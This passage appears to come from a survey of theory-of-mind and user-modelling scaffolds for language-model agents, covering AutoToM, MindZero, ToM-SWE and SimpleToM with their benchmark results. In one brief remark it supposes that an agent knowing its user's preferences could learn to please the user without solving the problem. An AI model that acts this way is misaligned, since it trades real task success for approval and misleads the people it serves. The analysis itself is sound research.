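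Weighing the hypotheses helped: giving them all equal weight lowered scores in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 9 points, and made no difference in the ninth. Leaving out the notes on what the person perceived usually lowered scores more, by up to 20.8 points, so much of the benefit on belief questions comes from tracking the person's perspective. On MMToM-QA, the only one of the three benchmarks in this test that asks about goals, the weights mattered more than the perception notes for two of the three models.

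AutoToM leaves the arithmetic to a program. As Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe it, a language model proposes a few possible values for each unknown, such as the person's goal or belief. It then estimates separate probabilities, for example how likely an action is given a certain belief and goal, and the program combines them using Bayes' rule. AutoToM begins with only the latest action and as few unknowns as possible, then scores the result:

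*U* = −*H* − α|*M*|

*H* is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. |*M*| is the number of mental variables in the analysis, and α sets a small penalty for each. If *U* is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or includes one earlier step.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM first modeled only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50. That made *U* −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and goal to the model. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

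An early version of AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 44.0% to 75.5%. Kim and colleagues used a subset with letters in place of object names, so their results aren't directly comparable with these. Including every earlier step made AutoToM less accurate than letting it choose which ones to include, possibly because irrelevant steps distracted the model. In the inbox example, that would mean considering the stars but perhaps not last month's log.

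*U* measures confidence in the answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the language model overlooks the right goal or misjudges a likelihood, AutoToM can still reach its threshold and stop searching. Zhang and colleagues report such errors, including irrelevant hypotheses, missed variables, and poor likelihood estimates when several hypotheses are similar.

### Invented likelihoods

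The likelihoods in both systems are a language model's opinions. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, describe an alternative called LIRAS. A language model translates a scene into a formal description of the world and the person in it, and a conventional inference program calculates the rest. It uses this rule for the likelihood of an action *a* in situation *s*:

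P(*a* | *m*, *s*) ∝ exp(*Q*ₘ(*s*, *a*))

*Q* estimates how useful the action would be to someone with mental state *m*, which includes their goal. An action is therefore likely if it serves that goal better than the person's other options.

The researchers compared LIRAS's judgments with people's in two experiments from cognitive science, one about a student choosing a food truck and one about an astronaut crossing difficult terrain. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same formal descriptions but had to infer the answers itself, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.20. For OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that received only the original instructions and images, they ranged from 0.33 to 0.80.

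These models are now old, and Gemini had to do the whole inference at once, while Thought-Tracing and AutoToM require smaller judgments. But another experiment suggests why even a small judgment can go wrong. People judged which gem a player in a maze was after as the player headed for a key. When the instructions changed so that one key could open several doors, people judged a second gem just as likely, because the same key would lead to it. LIRAS made the same adjustment. The language models that Ying and colleagues tested without the inference program still favoured a single gem.

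The likelihood of an action depends on what else the person could have done. In the inbox example, the 0.2 under "more storage" should reflect what else people short of storage do, such as sorting their mail by size. A language model will readily produce a figure without considering these alternatives. The decision changes only when the likelihood under the client goal falls to about 0.12, so an agent could at least check whether a different estimate would change its choice.

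### Committing too early

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, studied helpers that have to act while they are still guessing. In a simulated home, one agent does a chore such as setting the table, while a helper watches and fetches things. The helper chooses an action by combining all its hypotheses:

P(action | behaviour) = Σ P(action | situation, *m*) · P(*m* | behaviour)

Here *m* is a hypothesis about the other agent's goal. A plate is useful under several hypotheses about dinner, so the helper can fetch one before it knows how many people are coming.

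MindZero is not a user-modelling scaffold in the sense used here, because it trains the language model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities. However, its experiments vary one ingredient at a time, which makes them useful for designing scaffolds too. During training, a model that offers hypotheses *m*ᵢ with probabilities *q*ᵢ receives this reward:

*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ log[P(actions | *m*ᵢ) · P(*m*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

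The first sum rewards hypotheses that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities. Nobody has to label the true goals. The table shows how much the helper sped up the chore when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without each component.

| Version | Speed-up (%) | Computation (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
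| Full MindZero | 19.1 | 201.2 |
| Without priors | 17.0 | 200.5 |
| With a single hypothesis | 10.3 | 132.6 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 5.2 | 245.1 |

Limiting the helper to a single hypothesis nearly halved the benefit, because it committed to a goal after seeing only a few actions. Using several hypotheses without the entropy bonus worked even less well. The researchers explain that the model became overconfident in one hypothesis too soon, so having more hypotheses is little use if the model assigns almost all the probability to one of them.

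Priors made the smallest difference, but without them the model could include every item in the house in the goal, which made any action look likely. A scaffold can have the same problem with a hypothesis such as "The user wants a better inbox", which seems to fit whatever the user does. A properly calculated likelihood would penalize such a vague goal, because the goal spreads its probability over many possible actions. A language model rating the fit in words may not apply that penalty.

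The opposite failure occurred in a simpler grid world, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no speed-up because their guesses changed constantly and the helper kept changing direction. Training wasn't essential in the household, though. When 12 people did the chores, Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23.4% and MindZero by 19.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Untrained Qwen3-4B sped them up by 2.6%.

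A prompted agent can commit too early in other ways. In Thought-Tracing, resampling may drop a goal that looked weak at first, and paraphrasing the remaining hypotheses will not bring it back. An agent can also count the same evidence more than once. The likelihoods in the inbox example are for the whole act of starring six emails. If the agent applied them separately to each star, the probability of the client goal would rise from 0.67 to over 0.99. But the user probably starred the client emails in a single pass, so the sixth star adds little evidence to the first five. Grundy made a similar mistake when three stereotypes all implied an interest that the user didn't have.

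### Predict, compare, revise

An agent can test its hypotheses by using them to predict what the user will do next. The AutoToM paper gives the formula for this, which multiplies the probability of each goal by the likelihood of the action under that goal and adds up the results. Suppose the agent puts the chance of the user opening a client email next at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 under the three goals. With the posteriors from the table, the overall probability is 0.5.

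The user opens the storage settings instead. If the likelihoods of this action were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.5, the agent had given it only about a 10% chance. The new posteriors are 0.10 for fewer newsletters, 0.14 for client mail and 0.77 for storage. Deleting newsletters is now worth 1.4 and sorting client mail 1.1. These values are close to each other and far below what the right action would be worth if the user wanted client mail answered, so the agent has good reason to ask.

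The agent should write down its prediction before the user acts, because a language model that is given the action first can make almost any goal fit it. Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove that the stated hypothesis drives the agent's own actions. If the agent keeps its notes between sessions, one week's posteriors can inform the next week's priors, although a goal for one weekend may not carry over to the next. Gena generally recommends cautious updates.

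Predictions are most useful for detecting a missing hypothesis. Suppose the user forwards all six starred emails to a colleague, which the agent had predicted was unlikely under each of the three goals. Those low probabilities suggest that a goal may be missing from the list. Bayes' rule can't show this, because it only compares the listed goals and one of them will still have the highest probability. The agent should then write new hypotheses, for example that the user is handing these clients over and starred the emails so that the colleague could find them. If that goal had been on the list from the start, with the same prior weight and likelihood as wanting the client mail answered, the probability that the user wanted it answered would have been 0.40 after the user starred the emails, not 0.67.

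Some evidence suggests that revising hypotheses can make results worse. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Thought-Tracing in which the model corrected its previous hypothesis before writing the next one. Scores fell in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 9 points, possibly because errors in the model's corrections accumulated. In that version, the model criticised its own guess without a failed prediction to learn from, so it is still unclear whether the full loop would do better.

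### Asking about hidden goals

When several hypotheses remain about equally likely, the agent can ask the user. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models would ask, and whether the answers helped. They used 500 planning puzzles from five families, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. In each puzzle, a person has several goals, but a robot knows only some of them, and the person has false beliefs about the starting situation. The language model saw the person's plan, the robot's incomplete list of goals, and the starting situation both as it was and as the person believed it to be. It then had to name all the person's goals.

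None of the four models asked a question. But they were asked directly what the goals could be and told to mark their final answer, so guessing was the obvious way to comply. The result is weak evidence of what they would do in a conversation that invited questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to ask the user questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was given the true goals, played the user and answered. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the tested model named all the true goals and no others, using the same final prompt with and without the answers. Some runs timed out, so the sets of puzzles differ slightly.

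| Puzzle family | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Gemma improved greatly in Blocksworld and hardly changed elsewhere. Qwen improved in Blocksworld but got worse in the other four families. With a second wording of the final prompt, Gemma's Blocksworld score rose from 11% to 47%, and Qwen improved in three families out of five.

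The results were poor partly because the simulated user's answers led the models to invent goals. Averaged over the five families, the share of Qwen's answers containing at least one goal the person did not have rose from 11% to 36%, and Gemma's rose from 17% to 33%. This happened in part because the simulated user often mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers. It also sometimes listed the goals, so a model could answer correctly by copying the list. A real user might describe their own wishes more accurately but is less likely to list them all.

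Most of the questions were about steps in the person's plan that the known goals didn't explain. In one puzzle, the plan included calibrating a camera for a certain objective, and the model asked whether the person wanted a picture of it. An email agent could similarly ask, "You starred six client emails. Should I draft replies to them?" If the user said no, the agent would know that its leading hypothesis is wrong.

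## A separate agent that remembers the user

An agent that asks its user a question usually loses the answer when the session ends. A developer who tells a coding agent on Monday to write the tests first has to repeat the instruction on Tuesday. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps what it learns between sessions. It pairs a coding agent, called the SWE (software engineering) agent, with a second language-model agent, called the ToM (theory of mind) agent, which models the user and writes no code.

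### How the two agents divide the work

Zhou, Chen and colleagues use one agent for software engineering (SWE) and another to remember the user, although one agent could do both jobs. They separate the jobs because a long conversation history would crowd the SWE agent's context and distract it from the code, and because developers can then choose a different model for each. The separation also allows the history to stay on the user's computer while the SWE agent runs in the cloud.

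The SWE agent has two extra tools to communicate with the ToM agent. During a session, it can call `consult_tom`, which sends a question and the conversation so far to the ToM agent and adds the ToM agent's suggestion to the SWE agent's context. After the session, it calls `update_memory`, which has the ToM agent process the session.

The ToM agent's memory has three tiers.

1. The first holds raw sessions, the complete records of past work.
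2. The second holds a model of each session: what the user was trying to do, their apparent emotions, and preferences inferred from particular messages. In the paper's example, a developer writes "Help me migrate the user data", and the ToM agent records that they want to preserve data integrity and would prefer to migrate in stages. The message itself mentions neither, so both are mental-state hypotheses.
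3. The third is an overall model of the user, which combines patterns from many sessions. An example entry describes a senior backend developer who likes concise replies, prefers questions at the start, and wants tests written first.

Only the overall model is always in the ToM agent's context. For more detail, the agent can search the lower tiers with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query, or open a file from them. By default, it can take up to three of these actions before it has to answer.

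### One vague request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "implement a web scraper". The request leaves open which Python library should fetch the pages, and the current session may not show whether the developer prefers `requests` or the newer `httpx`. Suppose also that the developer, like one of the user profiles in the paper, wants all questions before the work starts, answers only the first when asked several, and usually replies in under 15 words. The system could then work as follows.

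1. The SWE agent calls `consult_tom` and asks what this developer is likely to expect.
2. The ToM agent sees in the overall model that the developer is brief and wants questions early. The model doesn't mention libraries, so the agent searches old sessions and finds one in which the developer replaced `requests` with `httpx`.
3. It suggests using `httpx` and asking one question now, the most important one. It attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.
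4. The SWE agent asks which pages to scrape, gets a short answer, and writes the scraper with `httpx`.
5. When the session is over, the SWE agent calls `update_memory`. The ToM agent writes a model of the session and, if it has learned something new, changes the overall model.

The user model affected the code only through the choice of library. It also affected how the SWE agent got the rest of the specification from a developer who dislikes questions, and this second effect may explain much of the system's success in tests.

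### The Stateful SWE benchmark

SWE-bench is a widely used collection of issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a coding agent has resolved each one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues adapted it into the Stateful SWE benchmark, which tests memory.

They collected 453 sessions, with consent, from developers working with agents on OpenHands, an open-source platform. They used these sessions to derive 15 developer profiles, each combining an interaction style with a set of coding preferences. Every profile has a history of 20 sessions from a single developer. GPT-5 rewrote the developer's messages in these sessions to fit the profile, for example by shortening them if the profile includes a preference for brevity.

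The researchers then paired the profiles with 500 SWE-bench issues. GPT-5 simulated the user and rephrased each issue as a casual opening request. It had the full issue description and the hints that come with the original issue. The agent could read the history and question the simulated user. The researchers used the original tests to check whether the agent had succeeded.

With Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, the ToM-SWE system resolved 59.7% of the issues, while CodeAct, the standard OpenHands agent, resolved 18.1%. These figures come from the abstract of *TOM-SWE*, including the one in the ICML 2026 listing. The introduction to an earlier version gives 57.4% and 13.5%, but the gap exceeds 40 points in both cases. On Ambiguous SWE-bench, an existing benchmark that removes details from the issues but provides no history, ToM-SWE scored 63.4% and CodeAct scored 51.9%.

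A gap of 40 points is surprisingly large, given what the histories contain. They come from the developers' other work, and a detail such as a preference for descriptive branch names won't help an agent pass a hidden test. The main thing the agent lacks is the issue description, which the simulated user has. The agent can get some of it by asking one question at the start, but may get no reply if it asks four questions halfway through. So the benchmark probably largely measures how well an agent extracts a specification from a difficult user. A user model can legitimately help with that, but a simpler scaffold might achieve some of the same benefit. A useful control would be a second agent that has no information about the user and only reminds the SWE agent to ask its most important question before it starts.

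The ToM agent may also help in ways unrelated to the user. Its prompt includes a special case for analysing GitHub issues, so some of its suggestions may be technical.

### Remembering sessions or modelling the user

Zhou, Chen and colleagues included a baseline, RAGCodeAct, that has no ToM agent and searches the raw session history itself while it codes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, access to the history lowered the share of resolved issues from 18.7% to 14.4%. The table shows the simulated users' average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, for three models used as the SWE agent.

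| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct, no history | 2.26 | 2.57 | 2.48 |
| With retrieval from raw sessions | 2.32 | 3.09 | 2.54 |
| With the ToM agent | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.24 |

Retrieval alone accounts for half of the total gain for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost none of it for the other two models. This comparison is not quite fair because the ToM agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in all these experiments, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was paired with a newer model as well as given a user model. The Claude Sonnet 4 results avoid this problem, although the ToM agent still adds computation.

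The researchers also tried having one Claude Sonnet 4 agent do both the coding and the user modelling. In a preliminary run on 100 issues, it resolved 27.17%. They attribute the low rate to the load on a single context, and did not test further for lack of budget. If the result holds on the full benchmark, most of the improvement requires a separate agent, not just an explicit user model.

The capability of the second agent also matters. When GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, served as the ToM agent, the system resolved 38.0% of 100 sampled issues and the ToM agent cost about $0.02 per session. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.17 in the same role, adding 16% to the SWE agent's typical cost of $1.08. The ToM agent's costs cover consultation while the SWE agent is solving the problem, so the analysis after each session may cost extra.

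Independent evidence suggests that searching old conversations is a poor way to find preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, gave personal assistants 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, who revealed through their reactions how they liked to be helped. The assistants then had to choose, for instance, whether to confirm an action with the user first. Without memory, they chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. With three retrieval systems, accuracy was between 49.9% and 50.0%. A single summary file that the assistant read in full raised it to 59.2%.

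Li and colleagues then checked what the assistants had seen before choosing. Retrieval had supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the summary file. In two cases they traced in detail, every system had stored the preference, but the retrieval systems failed to find it. In one, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder, and simple retrieval later returned the reminder without the objection. A search for material similar to the current request tends to find old sessions on the same subject, but a user may have expressed the relevant preference while working on something else. An overall model such as ToM-SWE's third tier avoids this problem if the summary includes the preference.

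### Simulated users as judges

GPT-5 played the users in the Stateful SWE benchmark and gave the satisfaction scores. Zhou, Chen and colleagues reviewed 30 of the scores by hand, and their own ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.86. This indicates that GPT-5 applied the profiles much as the researchers would, but the developers behind the profiles might have rated the same work differently.

Several of the same researchers later compared simulators with people directly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier by supplying more information at once and complaining less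 when something went wrong. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, GPT-5 scored 72.4, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

The simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were much higher for humanlikeness and higher for willingness to use the agent again, though slightly lower for task completion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. However, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that prompted models simulate people poorly because they are too predictable and cooperative.

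Some of the simulated users in the Stateful SWE benchmark are less cooperative, and ignore questions or refuse to answer them. But a curt simulator is not necessarily realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated judges are a particular problem for research on user models. The simulated developer in this benchmark is a written list of preferences, and the ToM agent has to reconstruct such a list from a history that GPT-5 edited to match it. Real developers contradict themselves and want different things in different projects, so their histories are harder to summarise.

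The judge's leniency matters most when the code fails. With Claude Sonnet 4, the ToM-SWE system failed to resolve the issue but still received a high satisfaction score in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for CodeAct. Zhou, Chen and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. A real user who still has the bug might give a lower score. An agent that knows its user's preferences might also learn to please them without solving their problem, which is similar to the effect of stored profiles on how much a model agrees with its user.

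The tests also have limits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench to review patches that had passed the automated grader, and the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) takes a third approach, converting a user's characteristics into coding requirements that a program can check, though the researchers note that human satisfaction needs separate validation.

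### Three weeks with 17 developers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested ToM-SWE with 17 software developers, who used it for three weeks in their everyday work. In 209 sessions, the ToM agent made 174 suggestions, which the developers could accept, modify or reject. They accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% after changes, which gives the 86% in the paper's abstract.

Acceptance was highest, at 92%, when the request was about understanding code. The researchers also examined 50 suggestions closely and found that the ToM agent did well when a request was moderately vague but had some technical context, such as one to refactor a named class. It did much worse when the request contained almost no information, which is when a user model would be most valuable. Accepted suggestions typically had confidence scores of 90% to 95%, while rejected ones were often lower, around 70%. If that pattern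 holds up, the system could withhold suggestions below a confidence threshold, as Horvitz's LookOut did.

The study had no control group, and the researchers make no claim about productivity. An acceptance rate can't show whether the developers finished sooner or wrote better code than they would have with the SWE agent alone. It also can't show that the suggestions were personal. Two of the suggestions the paper quotes are to add a test for a new function and to keep edits minimal, which many developers would accept from an agent with no memory of them. People may also accept advice because it is in front of them, as the Excel users in Horvitz's experiment did.

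A study could control for the second of these by giving developers suggestions based on somebody else's profile and seeing whether they accept fewer.

### Someone else's profile works as well

In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) ran nearly this experiment, but with simulated developers. They took 206 real sessions by 13 developers and used most of each developer's sessions to write a "skill", a short file describing how that person likes to communicate and work. A language model kept a rule in the file only if the developer had given evidence for it in at least two sessions. The researchers then put the file directly into the coding agent's prompt, with no second agent to consult, and replayed the remaining sessions with a language model in the developer's place.

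Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished work out of 100. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting, averaged over five random splits of the sessions.

| File in the agent's prompt | Score | Replays in which the developer had to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's, chosen at random | 67.75 | 27.6% |
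| One generic file based on all developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

Another developer's file did as well as the target developer's own. Only the generic file was significantly better than no file, and it scored almost the same (68.37) when Huang and colleagues left out the target developer's sessions. None of the files reduced the need for follow-up messages. The target developer's own file scored higher than no file in six of eight model pairings, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

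Two doctoral students checked 91 claims in the files against the developers' sessions, and each found at least weak support for about 87% of them. So a description of the user can be largely true and still make no measurable difference, because it repeats what most users want or is irrelevant to the task.

Personal files did seem to help when the developer had done similar work before. On tasks with at least six related past sessions, scores with the developer's own file were 10.2 points higher than with no file, 8.9 higher than with a stranger's and 5.7 higher than with the generic one. The result comes from 12 tasks in one of the five splits, so it justifies little more than a larger experiment.

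Differences in the opening messages and user histories may explain why ToM-SWE gained 40 points when these files gained two. Huang and colleagues began each replay with the developer's real first message, whereas the Stateful SWE benchmark begins with a request that a simulator has made casual. Their histories were also unedited, with one-off corrections mixed in among lasting preferences. The two systems can't be compared directly because they differ in too many other ways, including the models and the scoring. Nobody has shown that ToM-SWE's suggestions depend on having the right user's memory. Swapping the memories of two profiles in its benchmark would test that directly.

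### Errors that outlast the session

With a tiered memory, a wrong guess about the user can affect later conversations, because the ToM agent writes the overall model from its own session models. If it mistakes a one-off instruction for a habit in a session model (the second tier), it may then record that habit as a fact about the person in the overall model (the third tier), which is in context at the start of every later consultation.

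The memory's format affects how easy such an error is to find. In the published example, the overall model stores preferences as plain phrases, such as "Always add type annotations", without a confidence value or a link to the sessions behind them. Grundy stored both in 1979. The ToM agent can still search the raw sessions for the original evidence, but something must first prompt it to check the entry.

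Models also often leave information out of user profiles. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, tests whether a model can reconstruct user profiles from records of past behaviour. The reconstructions covered 51.67% of the true profiles on average, even though the simulated users had been given their preferences as explicit instructions, which may have left traces in the records.

An assistant can also remember a preference correctly but apply it in the wrong setting. One of Li and colleagues' simulated users asked the assistant, in a personal conversation, to deal with one task at a time. The summary file stored this as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together. When users had different preferences at work and at home, assistants with the summary file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with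 21.8% for assistants with no memory.

Preferences also change. Li and colleagues had each user revise five preferences after something went wrong, such as a message going out too early. With the summary file, the assistants chose correctly both before and after the change in only 25.4% of cases, though this was better than the 11.2% without memory.

An outdated memory can be just as relevant to a request as a current one, so better search won't solve this problem. If a user has switched from `requests` to `httpx`, a search for web scraping will still find the old sessions that used `requests`. *PACMI* (2026) therefore proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that new evidence against one can also count against the conclusions drawn from it. It keeps outdated entries as history, since the agent may still need them to answer questions about last year's code.

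An agent can also revise its user model too readily. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases in which a user's situation has changed, warns that incorrect updates may cause an assistant to overrule preferences that are still valid. If the developer uses `requests` once because a client's project requires it, the ToM agent has to decide whether to change the overall model, record an exception for that client or leave the model alone. The session may not contain enough evidence to decide, so the developer has to be able to see and correct the entry.

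## From a correct belief about the user to a fitting action

An agent can be right about what its user believes and still do the wrong thing. The assistant in the shared-folder example might correctly write that the user thinks the budget is in Drafts, and then share Drafts anyway. Researchers have measured this failure by questioning models about characters in short stories, and more recently by having models interact with a partner.

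### Mary and the mouldy chips

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models write two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket cashier. Three questions follow the story.

1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
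3. Judgement: Mary paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question is explicit, because it asks about the mental state directly. The other two are applied: the model has to use Mary's ignorance without a hint that it matters. The explicit-to-applied gap is the difference between the two kinds of accuracy:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) put these questions to three small models. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the mental-state questions right, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions, an average gap of 71.9 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the errors are systematic. The model usually predicts that Mary will report mould she doesn't know about, and then criticises her for paying. This looks like the perspective leakage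 that Qian and colleagues described, except that here the model has shown it can name the right perspective.

The size of the gap depends on how answers are scored. Gu and colleagues had the models write an answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to each option. Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of about 42 points when it writes its answers. Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.4% of the judgement questions right when it wrote its answers and 74.0% when its option probabilities were compared.

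The explicit score also has a weakness. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. GPT-oss-20B scored 100% by answering "no" every time, which doesn't show that it can tell who knows what.

### What different prompts recover

To give a mental-state reminder, the program first asks the model the mental-state question, then inserts that question and the model's own answer between the story and the applied question. With the reminder, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 63.2% on behaviour questions and from 26.2% to 34.0% on judgement questions.

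Saxena and colleagues also tried including one answered behaviour question from the same family of scenarios as a worked example. This raised behaviour accuracy to 66.0%, but judgement accuracy fell to 14.0%. The model may have learned what a correct behaviour answer looks like without learning to use the character's beliefs, because the right choice is always the action of somebody who doesn't know.

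The researchers ran other prompts on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, and on OpenToM and DynToM. OpenToM includes questions about attitudes and the consequences of what a character saw, while DynToM's questions cover how two characters' mental states change over five scenes. The scratchpad prompt lists what to track, such as beliefs and intentions. Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy, including explicit questions, for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B in that order.

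| Prompt | SimpleToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | DynToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 69.4 / 51.5 / 57.6 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 32.6 | 40.5 / 42.5 / 35.6 | 35.7 / 19.7 / 13.0 |
| Step by step | 68.5 / 57.0 / 59.9 | 42.6 / 38.8 / 32.7 | 41.0 / 41.6 / 31.5 | 35.7 / 24.5 / 14.4 |
| Reminder | 77.0 / 65.5 / 64.1 | – | – | – |
| Scratchpad | – | 43.8 / 43.0 / 34.8 | 40.4 / 45.8 / 35.8 | 38.4 / 20.8 / 14.3 |
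| SimToM | – | 38.8 / 41.8 / 31.7 | 45.6 / 48.1 / 34.4 | – |
| SymbolicToM | – | 43.0 / 47.5 / 25.7 | 42.7 / 48.8 / 28.9 | – |
| Worked examples | 62.4 / 59.8 / 66.7 | 60.6 / 60.3 / 39.5 | 60.4 / 56.4 / 28.9 | 39.9 / 32.6 / 13.3 |

No prompt works best on every benchmark, partly because the benchmarks require different things. A SimpleToM story depends on a single fact, which the reminder supplies. The difficulty in Hi-ToM is tracking who thinks what about whom, so a belief tracker is more useful there, at least for Llama. DynToM's questions are about how mental states change. Even when the researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene, Qwen reached only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%.

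Results also vary by model. SymbolicToM raised Llama's scores by about six points on both Hi-ToM and OpenToM and lowered GPT-oss's by about seven. With this method, the model has to answer from its own notes, which may be poor.

Some of these prompts also had little chance of working. The scoring program reads the probability of each option immediately after the prompt, so a model told to think step by step cannot write any steps. For the same reason, it cannot use the scratchpad on Hi-ToM and OpenToM. The SimToM version puts the full story back into the second prompt, which undoes the filtering. These rows are therefore little evidence of how well the methods work when fully implemented.

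### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The models may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a mental state to behaviour, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it unless prompted. A scaffold could fix the second problem but probably not the first.

The reminder is the best evidence for unused ability because the only answer it adds is one the model has just given, although it also signals that the character's awareness matters, which a real request would not do. Worked examples are weaker evidence because they bring in correct answers from outside. The researchers' own method does this too, by briefly training a small add-on to the model on answered questions before each test. On SimpleToM, this training added 1.3 to 5.5 points to the score from the reminder alone. On Hi-ToM, it raised Llama's score from 41.4%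 to 54.4%, but training on the same stories without the answers left the score at 41.4%.

In the DynToM result, correct mental states helped very little, which fits a missing ability better than an unused one. But a different prompt might still have worked, so the result doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The experiments do establish that, on some tasks, these models can do more than their answers to a plain question suggest.

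The gap can also reverse. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. A model can have a small gap and still do poorly on both kinds of question. On OpenToM, Llama scored 46.1% on the explicit questions and 40.9% on the applied ones, a gap of 5.2 points.

### The gap in larger models

Saxena and colleagues tested only models with up to 20 billion parameters, but the gap also appears in much larger ones. In the 2026 version of *SimpleToM*, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on mental states, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap, with scores of 97.3%, 73.8% and 65.8%. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning alone does not close the gap.

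*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. The models first inferred a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust from part of a conversation, and most got at least 80% right. In a second task, they saw only a list of these mental states and picked which of four continuations came next. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, at about 83%, was the only exception among the 14 models, which included GPT-5.

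An agent that reads a stored user profile without the sessions behind it is in a similar position, although it does see the current request. The second task is artificially hard, and accuracy rose as the researchers restored parts of the conversation. They also discarded almost half of the items because human checkers often disagreed about them. A domain expert answered all 20 sampled items correctly. When the researchers gave Gemini's reasoning to weaker models, scores rose by up to 76 points, but reasoning that argues for one option may simply give them Gemini's answer.

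If a model understands how mental states lead to actions, its predictions of actions from mental states should also be consistent with its inferences of mental states from actions, as Bayes' rule requires. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were unrelated. GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too. Gemini's result suggests that at least part of the gap closes as models improve.

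### Finding out what a partner wants

The stories contain everything the model needs to infer the mental state, but an assistant often has to ask. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game that separates asking from using the answer. A persuader chats with a target who will choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, and the target has preferences about them. The target doesn't know four of the nine effects. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but the other two would lead them to choose a different one, so telling the target everything fails.

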